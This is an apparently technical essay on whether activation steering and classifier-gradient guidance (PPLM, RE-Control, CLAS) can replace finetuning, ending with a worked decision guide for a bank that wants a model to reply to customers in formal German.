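Whether steering can replace finetuning depends partly on whether the model can already do the task. The clearest test comes from image and video generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) took eight generators that other developers had improved with reinforcement learning, for instance to render written words correctly. For each one, they froze the original model and added a set of vectors to its activations, using the same set for every prompt. They fitted the vectors so that the frozen model's predictions matched the improved model's.

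The vectors trained to reproduce the effect of finetuning recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of its improvement in the six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% in the two video models. For one image model, the vectors had 0.29 million parameters, compared with 18.8 million in the corresponding LoRA. Vectors trained directly by reinforcement learning, without a finetuned model as a target, improved both tested rewards slightly more than finetuning did.

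Supervised finetuning was harder to replace. The vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness from finetuning a model to draw a person it had never seen, and a LoRA of the same size recovered more. Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly steers a model towards what it can already compute, whereas a model has to learn a new face.

Computing the vector by averaging the difference between the two models' activations recovered 21.5% of the gain in written words, while fitting it to the output recovered 94.4%. This agrees with AxBench, where edits trained on the desired text usually did better than edits derived from activations alone.

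Formality in a major language is probably more like the first case than the second, though the comparison with image models is only an analogy. Guidance gave weak results for informal Hindi, which suggests that a classifier's gradient may not lead to a suitable edit even when one exists.

### What these results say about classifier gradients

FLAS, CLAS, SKOP and Steer2Edit run without backpropagation at generation time. FLAS steers with a trained network, CLAS with a fixed direction and a learned strength, SKOP with a fixed vector, and Steer2Edit with edited weights. In their survey of steering methods, Jin and colleagues list only K-Steering as following a classifier's gradient.

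CLAS does use such gradients beforehand. Its usual direction comes from a nonlinear classifier f trained on the labelled prompts. The program computes the classifier's gradient g at every training example and averages the products:

M = (1/n) Σ g gᵀ

The direction d is the leading eigenvector of M, the direction along which the classifier's score changes most over the whole data set. It summarizes many gradients in one vector, which is computed before generation starts.

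AxBench is the most relevant to guidance because it tested the fixed direction that guidance reduces to when it edits the hidden state with a linear two-class classifier. That direction's poor score is evidence against this simple version, although the same kind of direction did reasonably well in the CLAS study. The score is weak evidence about K-Steering, whose classifier is nonlinear, and weaker still about PPLM, which sends the gradient back through the language model. None of the studies above ran PPLM. FLAS shows that multi-step edits that adapt to the text can beat a prompt, but not that a classifier trained on a few hundred sentences would supply good edits.

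The recent method most similar to PPLM is RE-Control, from *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (2024) by Kong, Wang and colleagues. It replaces PPLM's attribute classifier with a value function V, a small network that takes the hidden state of an unfinished response and predicts how highly a reward model will rate the finished one. Training pushes V at each token toward V at the next token, and V at the last token toward the reward. During generation, RE-Control moves the hidden state along the gradient of V before choosing each token.

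V therefore learns to judge unfinished text, unlike PPLM's classifier. Kong and colleagues report that RE-Control beat other generation-time methods and needed far fewer resources than finetuning. That comparison with finetuning is about resources, so it doesn't show which method gives better control from the same labels. RE-Control also learns from a reward for whole responses, such as one for helpfulness, rather than from a few hundred sentences marked "formal" or "informal".

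### A decision with 400 labelled sentences

Suppose a bank wants a model to answer customers in formal German and has 400 German sentences, half labelled formal and half informal. The steps below start with the tests that take the least work, and most teams should be able to stop early.

The bank should set aside 100 labelled sentences for testing and not use them for training, tuning or prompt examples. If 90 of 100 outputs are correct, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus six points, so a difference of two or three points between methods could easily be due to chance. The bank should also test on a sample of real customer messages, because the labelled sentences may not resemble them.

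The **prompt** should name the form ("address the customer as Sie") as well as describe the situation. If the results fall short, the next step is to add a handful of the labelled sentences as examples. In translation, two examples raised Claude 3 Sonnet's score from 84% to 96%. With a capable model, this will usually be enough. Unlike activation steering, prompting also works when the provider gives no access to activations.

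**The choice also depends on whether the model can write formally at all.** If instructions fail, perhaps because the model is small or was built only to translate, the bank can generate ten outputs for each test message and count the formal ones. If 30% are formal, ten attempts will include at least one formal output 97% of the time, and a classifier trained on the remaining 300 sentences can pick it out. At 3%, ten attempts will include one only 26% of the time. The same rate can be used to predict roughly how well guidance would work. In the translation experiments, guidance multiplied the odds by about 10, which would raise 30% to 81% but 3% to only 24%, so a model that almost never writes "Sie" needs finetuning.

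**The choice depends partly on where the sentences come from.** Finetuning needs good example replies, each paired with the message it answers. If the 150 formal sentences left for training come from real replies to customers, LoRA is the natural choice, and 150 is more than the 72 responses per concept on AxBench. If the customers' messages are missing, a stronger model can write them, similarly to how Hsu and colleagues had one write the example answers for five of their tasks. If the sentences come from film subtitles, the bank can still train a classifier on them, use it to select formal replies from the model's own output, and finetune on those.

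If a bank runs an open model and can't or won't finetune it, a fixed vector is a better first step than classifier gradients. The mean difference between the 150 formal and 150 informal sentences takes minutes to compute and adds almost no computation when applied, though its strength needs tuning. If some messages come out too weak and others garbled, the next step is to learn the strength, as in CLAS, which needs perhaps ten good example replies. Classifier gradients are worth trying after that if the fixed vector fails because different contexts need different edits, and if the bank can check that the gradient changes the words and not only the classifier's score.

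**Number of attributes and traffic.** One fixed form of address for every customer favours finetuning, because a merged LoRA adds no computation at generation time. Two forms of address, three reading levels and six tones make 36 combinations. Prompting can handle these without further training, and a single finetuned model can handle them if its training examples are tagged. Keeping a separate adapter for each combination would be a nuisance, so switching between classifiers at generation time has some appeal, but it is slow. At the three seconds per sentence that Liu and Niehues measured, one machine working on one sentence at a time produces 28,800 sentences a day, which is plenty for a team drafting letters but too slow for a busy chat service.

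**The winning method needs the same checks.** The bank should compare the winning method with the instruction alone on the 100 held-out sentences and on the customer messages, and have a German speaker read some of the replies. It should also test something unrelated to tone, such as whether the reply gets the customer's balance right, because the model that couldn't find the price of the pizza would have passed a test of tone.
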